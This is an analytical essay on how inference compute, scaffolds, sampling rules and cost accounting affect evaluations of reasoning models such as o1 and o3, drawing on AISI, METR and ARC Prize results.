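# Reasoning models as a test of whether AI evaluation methods transfer

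## Behavioural tests, reasoning models and inference compute

Companies and governments find out what an AI system can do mainly through behavioural evaluations. They give the system tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or simulated attacks on a computer network, and score its outputs without examining its internals, which in a language model are billions of numerical weights. Developers use these evaluations to compare their models in public, and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute use them to judge whether a model has become dangerous, for instance as a tool for hacking.

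Evaluators built many of their methods for language models that answered almost immediately. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the release of an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers and scores higher when allowed to reason for longer. The computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training, is called inference compute or test-time compute. Once scores depended heavily on it, evaluators had to decide how much to allow, how to report it, and whether scores from older set-ups still meant the same thing. Reasoning models are therefore a good case for studying transfer, which is whether a test method still gives valid results on a kind of system its designers did not have in mind.

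### Why a behavioural test might work on any system

A behavioural evaluation needs tasks, outputs and a score. None of these depends on the system's architecture (the design of its internal computation), so in principle an evaluator can give the same arithmetic exam to a person, a pocket calculator and a language model.

Researchers who study the measurement of intelligence worked on this idea well before large language models existed. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a "universal test" as one that applies to any biological or artificial system, present or future. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, worked out what such a test would require. The task must stay exactly the same for every subject, while the evaluator fits the interface to each one: a string of characters for a program, a picture for a human. A fair interface neither gives away part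 of the solution nor hides information about the task. Time belongs to the interface too. Some subjects are fast and others slow, and if speed is no part of the ability in question, the evaluator has to look for the time allowance at which each subject does best. They write the result as

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim τ→∞ Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

Here π is the subject, M is the class of tasks, and θ is a configuration of timing and signal resolution from the set Θ. Υ is the result of a non-universal test that lasts time τ. A subject's score is its best score under any configuration, given unlimited testing.

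An evaluator with limited time can try only some of the configurations, so the measured score will tend to be too low. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point to research on animal cognition, where finding the right set-up for a species has taken decades in the hardest cases. They also warn that a very long search may train the subject, so that the result mixes what it could do beforehand with what it learned during the test. People who evaluate language models call this search elicitation, meaning the evaluator's work to get a model to show the best performance it is capable of.

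It is unclear how far this universality extends. *AI Evaluation* itself acknowledges that evaluation gets harder the less the evaluator knows about the subject, and that human intelligence testing works because psychologists designed it specifically for humans. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls measuring all possible systems at once "a colossally difficult endeavour" and warns that simple adaptations of experiments from cognitive science will fail on AI. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recall that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small Perl program that scored relatively well on many IQ tests. The questions, answers and marking were sound, but the program's score did not justify a claim about intelligence, because a person who does well on such a test usually has many other abilities and the program had none of them.

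The belief that behavioural tests work on any architecture combines two claims. It is close to true that an evaluator can run such a test on almost any system, but the claim that the score means the same thing needs an argument for each new kind of system.

### The six parts of a test

For that argument, it helps to split a test into components, because a new kind of system may disrupt one and leave the rest alone. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole inference system as the object of evaluation: the model, its prompt, its budget, the rule for choosing among several answers, the rule for stopping, and the scorer. A slightly coarser split into six parts is enough for most purposes. The right-hand column of the table fills in these parts for the UK AI Security Institute's run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs that a model carries out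 by typing commands into a computer terminal. The run is reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

| Part | What the evaluator decides | Terminal-Bench, as McFadyen and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which problems stand for the ability | 86 command-line jobs |
| Prompt and scaffold | The instructions, and the software around the model | One general scaffold with command-line and Python tools |
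| Compute budget | How much computing the model may use | 10 million tokens per attempt |
| Sampling and aggregation | How many attempts, and how to combine them | Five independent attempts per task in each condition, then an average |
| Scoring | What counts as success | Automatic checks on the finished work, pass or fail |
| Conclusion drawn | What claim the score supports | A lower bound on what simple methods can elicit |

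A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one, and a token budget is the most tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. Budgets are hard to compare because McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens together, while other evaluators count only output tokens or limit the number of turns or hours instead. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. In the Terminal-Bench run, the scaffold passed the model's commands to the computer and the results back to the model. When the record of the work grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary the model had written, so that work could continue beyond what the model can read at one time.

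The parts also interfere with one another. If a model's score stops rising as its budget grows, the model may have reached its limit, but a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of a long record would produce the same result. An evaluator cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

### How a reasoning model differs from its predecessors

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned more. In the years before o1, the reward usually came from human feedback. People compared answers, and the model learned to give the sort they preferred. A reasoning model goes through a large amount of a different kind of training, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls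 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program can check the outcomes of the tasks, so this training needs no human judge.

OpenAI disclosed little about o1 beyond its use of "large-scale reinforcement learning". A much fuller account came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its technical paper on the model of that name. DeepSeek's engineers first trained a version called R1-Zero, directly from a base model that had only learned to predict text. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program then checked them, by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running a piece of code against test cases, and a further reward went to answers that placed the reasoning between marked tags. The training rule compares each answer with its 15 siblings:

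A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of answer i and A_i is its advantage, the amount by which it beats or trails the group. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards the text of the former and away from the text of the latter. It does this to the whole text, reasoning included, although the program never assessed the reasoning.

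Over 10,400 training steps, the model's answers grew steadily longer, although it was not rewarded for length. Its accuracy on the AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school mathematicians in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Length and accuracy both jumped at around step 8,200, when the engineers raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The token limit was thus already affecting the model's measured ability during training, before any outside evaluation.

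Training the finished DeepSeek-R1 took more than checkable rewards. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore added example conversations, a reward for keeping to one language and, for general requests, learned reward models that approximate human preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* comes close to calling the new method a replacement for learning from preferences, which describes R1-Zero better than the finished R1.

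Evaluators can also see more of some models' reasoning than of others'. OpenAI decided not to show users o1's raw chain of reasoning, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the chain unaltered for monitoring. Users see a model-generated summary instead. DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning before its answer. DeepSeek (2025) released it on January 20, 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify the model. A behavioural evaluation can score either model because it needs only the answer, but finding out why a model failed is much harder when its reasoning is hidden.

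Many reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting, typically low, medium or high, which controls how much the model tends to write before answering. This setting is separate from the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues set their models to high effort with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to the model, and an attempt of several million tokens contains many calls. OpenAI released its next major reasoning model, o3, in April 2025, and by 2026 the institute's comparison of leading OpenAI and Anthropic models used such a setting for every model.

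People disagree on whether this was a change of paradigm. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggests that o1 can be seen as an extension of the older trick of prompting a model to "think step by step". OpenAI, by contrast, stresses that the constraints on scaling its approach differ substantially from those on training with ever more text.

### Serial and parallel compute

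After setting a token budget, an evaluator still has to decide how to use it. For example, the evaluator could use one million tokens serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, in ten independent attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

If a problem needs about 300,000 tokens of connected work, such as a long calculation in which each step uses the last, only the single long attempt has room to finish it. Another problem might be quick to solve once the right opening idea is found. Suppose a short attempt finds that idea one time in five, and a long attempt, which tends to keep working on whatever it thought of first, finds it one time in four. At least one of the ten short attempts will then be correct about 89% of the time, against 25% for the long one.

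The ten attempts give the evaluator ten answers, of which on average two are right. If a problem counts as solved whenever any answer is correct, a measure called pass@k (here pass@10), the score is 89%. Taking a vote among the answers could give a much lower score from the same total compute, because the two correct answers win only if the eight wrong ones disagree with each other.

Real benchmarks differ in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues split fixed token totals over one, two, five or ten attempts and found the total at which ten attempts overtook one on pass@k. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, it was about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 9 to 10 million.

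### Why one model has many scores

OpenAI reported three scores for the same o1 model on the 2024 AIME: 74% with a single answer per problem, 83% with a consensus among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. The announcement used the 93% score to compare o1 with the top 500 students in the United States. The gain from extra answers varies by test, so one kind of score cannot be converted to another at a fixed rate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, consensus among 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

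Submission rules matter as much. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection strategy chose which 50 to submit, and would have averaged 156 with a random choice. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

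Effort settings further increase the number of scores one model can have. Hariri and colleagues gave 186 competition mathematics problems to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and collected 80 answers per problem at each of three effort levels.

| Effort | At least one of 80 answers correct | One answer, chosen without access to the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| Medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
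| High | 93.6% | 81.7% |

All six numbers come from the same model weights. The left column shows what the model can produce somewhere in its output, and the right column is closer to what a user would receive. More samples do not always help the user. With another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Hariri and colleagues chose the answer whose words the model had given the highest average probability. Accuracy fell from 75.6% with one sample to 65.8% with 80, even though the 80 samples included a correct answer for 91.7% of the problems.

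Earlier models' scores also varied with inference compute. Taking the consensus of 64 answers raised the score of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that preceded o1, from 9% to 13% on the same AIME. o1 could also improve accuracy within a single answer by reasoning for longer, and OpenAI's plots show accuracy rising smoothly as that compute grows. This is why McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report a capability curve, which plots the score against the inference compute allowed, instead of a single figure.

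### Three outcomes for each part

When a new kind of system arrives, each of the six parts of a test can fare in one of three ways.

- **Carried over unchanged.** Evaluators use the part as it stands and its results remain valid.
- **Adjusted in a setting.** The procedure stays the same, and its results are valid again once someone changes a number or an option, such as a token limit.
- **Replaced.** No setting of the old part gives valid results, so evaluators have to build or adopt a different one.

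All three depend on validity. The Perl program took its IQ tests without technical trouble, so running without trouble is not enough for a part to count as carried over. The line between adjustment and replacement is less clear. A larger token limit is plainly an adjustment, as when FrontierMath's usual budget went from 100,000 tokens to 1 million and McFadyen and colleagues raised it to 10 million. A scaffold that needs a new way of summarising old work before it can use those 10 million tokens is harder to classify, and careful people might disagree about it.

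OpenAI's AIME result shows that some parts of a test can transfer to reasoning models better than others. The same exam questions worked for GPT-4o and o1, but sampling had to be adjusted from one answer per question to 64 or 1,000. The conclusion transferred least well, because a student hands in only one paper. Ranking a model among students by the best-looking of 1,000 answers compares two different things unless the number of tries is reported with the ranking.

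## Adapting the test agent to o1

OpenAI released the full o1 model on December 5, 2024, after an early version called o1-preview. Several outside groups had brief access before the full release, including two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Another was METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. All three already had test agents for earlier models and had to modify them for o1.

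### The joint test

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. They compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and the June and October 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

Most of the tests used an agent, meaning a model inside a scaffold that lets it act. The scaffold ran a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model gave one command at a time and saw the command's output before choosing the next, until it finished or ran out of steps.

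The institutes limited the length of each attempt by messages, not tokens. Cybench is a set of 40 public hacking challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts per challenge, with 100 messages per attempt. On MLAgentBench, where the agent has to improve a machine-learning program, models also had ten attempts, each ending after 100 messages or 120 minutes of running tools.

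| Test | Measure | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US) | At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 45% | 35% |
| Cybench (US) | Average single attempt | 34.5% | 29.8% |
| Hacking tasks, technical non-expert level (UK) | At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks, apprentice level (UK) | At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US) | Average score; 0% is the unimproved program, 100% the best human result | 48% | 49% |
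| Software engineering (UK) | Average single attempt | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | Average single attempt | 57% | 58% |

The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level result as 46% in one of its summaries but 36% in its results section. The public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%, and describes o1 as largely on par with the other models except in cryptography. The exception comes from three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the third in only one, and all three count equally towards the 45%. o1 also kept solving new challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so the cap of 100 messages may have lowered its score more than theirs.

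In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. o1 did worse than PhD-level experts on four of the five question sets tested and about as well on the fifth, which is about reading tables. Access to Python and some biology packages raised its score on questions about DNA and protein sequences. On 33 questions about molecular cloning, taking the most common of 20 answers to each brought o1 up to the experts' level. US AISI did not try this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

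The institutes acknowledged that they gave every model the same number of attempts and messages without adjusting for cost, and that they spent much less than it would have cost to pay a person to do the tasks. They also noted that their error bars cover randomness in the outputs and the choice of tasks, but not the design of the agent. UK AISI tried only one type of agent in its hacking tests and said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

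### Why the older agents failed

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran the model on a separate development set of tasks, checked the results for signs that something other than ability was limiting it, adjusted prompts and environments, and then ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set and then ran everything again. They also added simple mechanisms that let the agent recover from errors.

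These repairs may not have been enough. UK AISI had looked for breakages in this agent by running development tasks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. One group of UK AISI tasks, Bugged Tools, gives the model tools that may return wrong results, and the model has to notice and still answer correctly. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, against 73% for o1-preview. Yet on GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, o1 beat every other model at all three levels of difficulty. This pattern looks more like trouble with one kind of interaction than a general weakness, although the institutes published no diagnosis. Over the 14 groups of short tasks, o1 averaged 55% and o1-preview 60%, but o1 would have averaged 59% if it had matched o1-preview on Bugged Tools.

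A ReAct agent only works if the model writes its commands in a form the software can read, stops to wait for the real output, and holds back its final answer until the work is done. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used one basic agent for most models but a slightly different one for o1-preview and o1, two models that seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback.

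Kwa and colleagues also read 32 failed runs by o1 and 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 repeated an action that was not working, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, by submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer. They caution that o1's failures are on harder tasks, because it succeeds at more of the easy ones. Training may also be part of the explanation, since a model that learned largely from questions with one checkable answer, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, could plausibly pick up a habit of answering too soon. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to settle this.

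US AISI's MLAgentBench agent happened to guard against the habit. Its submission tool returned an error until the model had used 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool time, and even then its response encouraged the model to keep working. With that rule, o1's best result out of ten attempts averaged 81%, the highest of the five models, although its lead over o1-preview's 78% was within the margin of error.

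Other breakages were unrelated to the model's behaviour. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Several of their scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI withdrew an option from o3 and o4-mini that tells a model to stop writing at a given piece of text. ReAct-style agents commonly use this option to halt the model after each command. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can also fail without crashing, in which case the evaluator sees only a low score.

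### METR's two-hour result

In 2024, METR reported its results by comparing models with people working under a time limit. Its August evaluation of GPT-4o used 77 tasks in 30 families, including software engineering, cybersecurity and research. The tasks take people from a few minutes to several hours. GPT-4o performed about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, with large error bars.

METR's main result for o1 appeared in OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He reports that o1, in a scaffold tailored to it, performed about as well as people given two hours per task, and he puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at half that. This compares average scores, so it does not mean that o1 could complete most two-hour tasks.

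METR did not consider the result a good upper bound. Its first efforts at tailoring the scaffold had raised performance significantly, which suggested that more work would raise it further. METR also did not know which tool-use formats OpenAI had trained the model on, so it had to find by trial and error what OpenAI could have told it. About 70% of the remaining failures looked spurious. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's report on o1 to January 31, 2025, eight weeks after the model's public release.

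### Spurious failures

A spurious failure comes from the test set-up or a superficial fault rather than a lack of the ability being tested. For example, an agent fails spuriously if it solves a programming task but submits the answer in a form the scaffold cannot read. In the clearest cases, a small fix removes the failure, but METR also applied the label to some faults that its staff did not expect to fix easily. One METR researcher estimated that a little effort had fixed about half of the spurious failures in earlier models.

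Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 runs out of 100, and 70% of its 60 failures, or 42 runs, are spurious. It then succeeded in 40 of the other 58 runs, or 69%. If small fixes remove the faults from half of the 42 runs, and those runs then succeed at the same 69% rate, the score rises from 40% to about 54%. Fixing all 42 would raise it to 69%. This assumes that faults are equally common in easy and hard tasks. If they occur mostly in long, hard tasks, where a model has more chances to make a mistake, the gain would be smaller.

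### What elicitation can prove

One genuine success proves that a model has an ability, even if it fails elsewhere. o1, for example, solved a reasoning task that METR had seen no public model solve. The evaluator still has to rule out luck and memorised answers. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately, partly so that models would not have seen them in training.

Failure proves much less than success. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. More attempts would narrow that range, but only for the prompt, scaffold and budget in use. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the evaluator has to assume that nobody will find a much better set-up after release. Users will have much longer to look for one than the few weeks that pre-release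 testers get.

OpenAI accepted the point in the system card, where it called its own danger tests a lower bound on the model's capabilities. thezvi answered that deciding whether a model is safe to release requires an upper bound. He is right in principle, but nobody can test every possible set-up. The practical remedy is to give testers advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a model with extra training on the task, a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, or the developer's knowledge of the model's tool formats. METR lacked that knowledge of tool formats when it tested o1, and OpenAI could easily have provided it.

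### Which o1 the testers had

thezvi noticed that o1 scored below o1-preview on several of the system card's tests of dangerous capabilities. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better. thezvi complained that OpenAI had published results for a weaker model under the name of the one it released. He asked the company which results applied to the released model, but had not received a substantive reply two days later. He also could not tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a version that uses more compute per question.

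Roon's defence was that these tests exist to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities, and that progress was too fast for the documents to keep up. The safety purpose makes the problem worse, because testing a weaker checkpoint can understate the released model's danger, whereas it would matter little in an advertisement. However, the evidence for a large gap between the two models is thin, because the claim that the released model was better "in every meaningful way" comes only from an employee.

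The outside testers were in the same position. US AISI and UK AISI say in one part of their report that they tested the version released on December 5, and in another that they tested an early version without all of the final safety measures. They decline to make claims about any other version. thezvi guessed from METR's strong result that it had the final o1, but METR, too, had an earlier checkpoint.

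The six parts of a test don't cover this problem, because the thing being tested changed while the method stayed the same. Evaluators of released models face it too, because some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found.

### Reasoning settings on agent tasks since o1

Later models let evaluators vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the model fixed. Kapoor and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning off and with it set to high, and o4-mini with it set to low and to high. The higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Some users concluded in 2025 that reasoning helped OpenAI's models on agentic programming but not Anthropic's. This study cannot confirm that because o4-mini was reasoning at both settings.

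Results from 2026 do not divide neatly by developer. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents find their way through unfamiliar tools, reports that higher effort helped both Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini completed all five tasks in 55% of episodes at low effort and in 100% at high effort. In a harder condition, the share rose from 10% to 90%. Each setting had only 20 episodes, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

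In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, raising effort from low to high significantly improved five of ten models and left four unchanged, but cut Gemini 3.5 Flash, also made by Google, from 13.5% to 3.0%. At high effort, that model fell into repetitive loops of reasoning and reached the test's limit of 20 steps in 91.9% of its failed rounds. A higher limit might have produced a smaller drop, though a model stuck in a loop can waste extra steps too. Models that wrote more reasoning tended to score lower, but raising the effort of any one model usually helped or made no difference, so comparing different models would have given the wrong impression of the effect of raising effort.

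*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents at higher effort often solve more tasks in total while failing some that they solved at lower effort. Chance alone could cause this, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An evaluator who wants to know everything a model can do might therefore run several effort levels and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The fair comparison is then with the same number of attempts at a single level, because each added effort level gives the agent another attempt.

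## ARC Prize's test of o3 and the cost-per-task rule

The institutes that tested o1 did not adjust their results for cost. On December 20, 2024, fifteen days after o1's release, the ARC Prize Foundation presented results for an early version of OpenAI's next model, o3. OpenAI had asked for tests at two settings, one of which used about 170 times as much computing as the other, so a score would have meant little without its cost.

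François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit, in April 2024. It maintains ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks whose tasks are easy for people and hard for AI systems. In the first two versions, each task shows example pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes a puzzle that o3 failed, in which the solver had to draw a line between the single blue squares and turn every rectangle it crossed blue. Language models had done badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024.

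### Six samples or 1,024

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports runs of o3 on two sets of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, one public and one semi-private. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private tasks, but it has to send them to the developer's servers when it tests a commercial model.

| Task set | Samples per task | Total tokens | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
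| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes |
| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% | not given |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% | not given |

On the semi-private set, o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample in both the cheap and expensive settings, so all the extra compute in the expensive setting went to running more samples in parallel. That would explain why a task took only about 11 times as long with 170 times the tokens. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*, calculated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per task in the expensive setting, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

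With the extra samples, o3 solved about 12 more tasks out of 100, or around 1.6 points for each doubling of the samples. Two measurements are too few to show whether the gains were leveling off. With only 100 tasks, each score has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, but the gain is unlikely to be noise because the larger public set shows a similar one.

ARC Prize does not explain how o3 arrived at an answer from 1,024 samples. Chollet, who saw the result as a qualitative break with earlier language models, speculated that an evaluator model guided a search through possible chains of reasoning. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how o3 selected its answer, as o1's exam results showed. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

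After this test, ARC Prize began requiring every result it reports to include efficiency, with cost per task as a first measure. Its public leaderboard already limited spending to $10,000 per run. The six-sample run stayed within that limit and took first place, while the 1,024-sample run did not qualify. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

### Three prices for the same tokens

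OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to use a substitute price. Willison recorded the first published cost of the six-sample public run as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize gave no cost for the expensive setting at the time.

In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports Knoop's reason, that o1-pro was a closer match for o3's true cost given the test-time compute involved. The estimate for the expensive setting rose from about $3,000 per task to about $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the price again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for o3-pro, and the estimate is now $4,560 per task.

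| Price in use from | Cost per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro) | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro) | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

All three rows use the same number of tokens. The first two rows multiply the semi-private token counts by the price implied by the public run's cost. By this arithmetic, the whole six-sample run cost about $2,000 at the first price, $20,100 at the second and $2,680 at the third. It therefore met the $10,000 limit in 2024, would have exceeded it in March 2025, and meets it again now.

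One row of ARC Prize's current table appears not to reflect the last change. For the six-sample public run, 111 million tokens at $80 per million comes to $8,880, or about $22 per task. The table gives $66,772, or $167 per task, which is ten times Willison's figure and so matches o1-pro's price. A reader comparing the rows would conclude that a public task cost six times as much as a semi-private one at the same setting, even though the public task used fewer tokens.

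Using o1-pro's prices to estimate o3's cost may also count some compute twice. OpenAI presumably charges more per token for o1-pro because the model uses extra compute behind each answer. ARC Prize's token counts seem to include every sample already, so multiplying them by o1-pro's price could count the parallel compute again. OpenAI has not published enough information to check this.

Comparisons across years also depend on which price is used for o3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, calculates a 390-fold improvement in efficiency between o3's expensive setting and GPT-5.2 Pro, a later OpenAI model that scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. The improvement would be about 2,900-fold with the March 2025 price and about 290-fold with the original price. The survey's explanation is that the improvement probably comes from less parallel sampling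 rather than better algorithms. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 Pro also beat o3's six-sample setting by 15 points and was cheaper at all three o3 prices.

Some cost differences remain large whichever of these prices is used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 84.7% for $0.17 per task, which is within 3 points of o3's best score at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Later models may also have had more exposure to ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Cost per task is reasonable for comparing systems whose costs differ by a factor of a thousand, but a twofold difference may only reflect which price list was used.

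### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again within a week. As with o1, the model outsiders had first tested differed from the one on sale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI confirmed. The released o3 could read images, had less test-time compute, and had gone through further training for chat and products. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released model was also smaller.

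| Measure | o3, low effort | o3, medium effort | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 53% | 21% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 score | 1.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | $1.22 | $2.52 | $0.05 | $0.23 |

The released o3 scored 53% at medium effort, about 23 points lower than the preview had with six samples. The retest cannot separate the effects of the smaller model, the lower compute, the missing ARC-AGI training and the tuning for chat. The 53% score is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use o3, since nobody could buy the preview.

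ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. The previous December, it had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on the new test even at high compute. The released model scored 1.9% and 2.9% at two effort levels, or about two and three tasks out of 120, so the test was too hard to distinguish the two levels. ARC Prize recognised this and called ARC-AGI-1 the more sensitive tool for models of that period.

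### Runs that did not finish

ARC Prize also ran both models at high effort, but could not score the results because the models failed to respond or timed out on most tasks. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, o3 answered 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. The smaller o4-mini answered 29 and got 89% of those right.

The large improvement those percentages suggest over the medium setting is unreliable, because the tasks that returned answers were not a random selection. ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often correct, and that models at lower settings also tended to fail the tasks that never returned. Models take longer on puzzles that are hard for them, so a time limit removes the hard puzzles first and leaves mostly easy ones.

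At high effort, o3 solved about 30 of 37 tasks (82%), and results for the other 63 are missing. Its score on all 100 tasks would be 30% if it had failed all the missing ones and 93% if it had solved them all. That range is too wide to say whether high effort was better than medium. ARC Prize left the high-effort scores off its leaderboard.

o3 returned 93 of 100 answers at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised the score only from 53% to about 57%. Counting missing answers as wrong is defensible when few are missing, although it makes the score depend partly on how reliable the developer's servers were during the test.

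The same bias affects a second finding from the retest. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answer, and ARC Prize suggested medium as the default for users who care about cost. However, this comparison excludes tasks that only high effort could solve. It shows that high effort wastes tokens on easy puzzles, as ARC Prize says, but not whether it helps on hard ones.

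Failed calls can raise the cost of a test as well as lower its score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that makes many calls to commercial models. ARC Prize's official run cost $38.99 per task and scored 72.9%, while the developers' own run on the public tasks cost $19.69 per task and scored 76.1%. The paper attributes the gap to failed calls. It reports that 84% of the 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 failed in the public run, which was the cheaper one. Failed calls would explain the official run's higher cost only if the failure rate was even higher there, which the paper assumes but did not measure. The paper also uses the $19.69 figure to call its solver comparable in cost to GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $15.72 per task, but at the official figure the solver cost about two and a half times as much.

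### Cost on the leaderboard

ARC Prize now plots every system's score against its cost per task. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line through one model's points at different effort levels, which gives a capability curve measured in dollars instead of tokens. The leaderboard marks missing answers as wrong and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit excludes o3's 87.5% score at any of the three prices.

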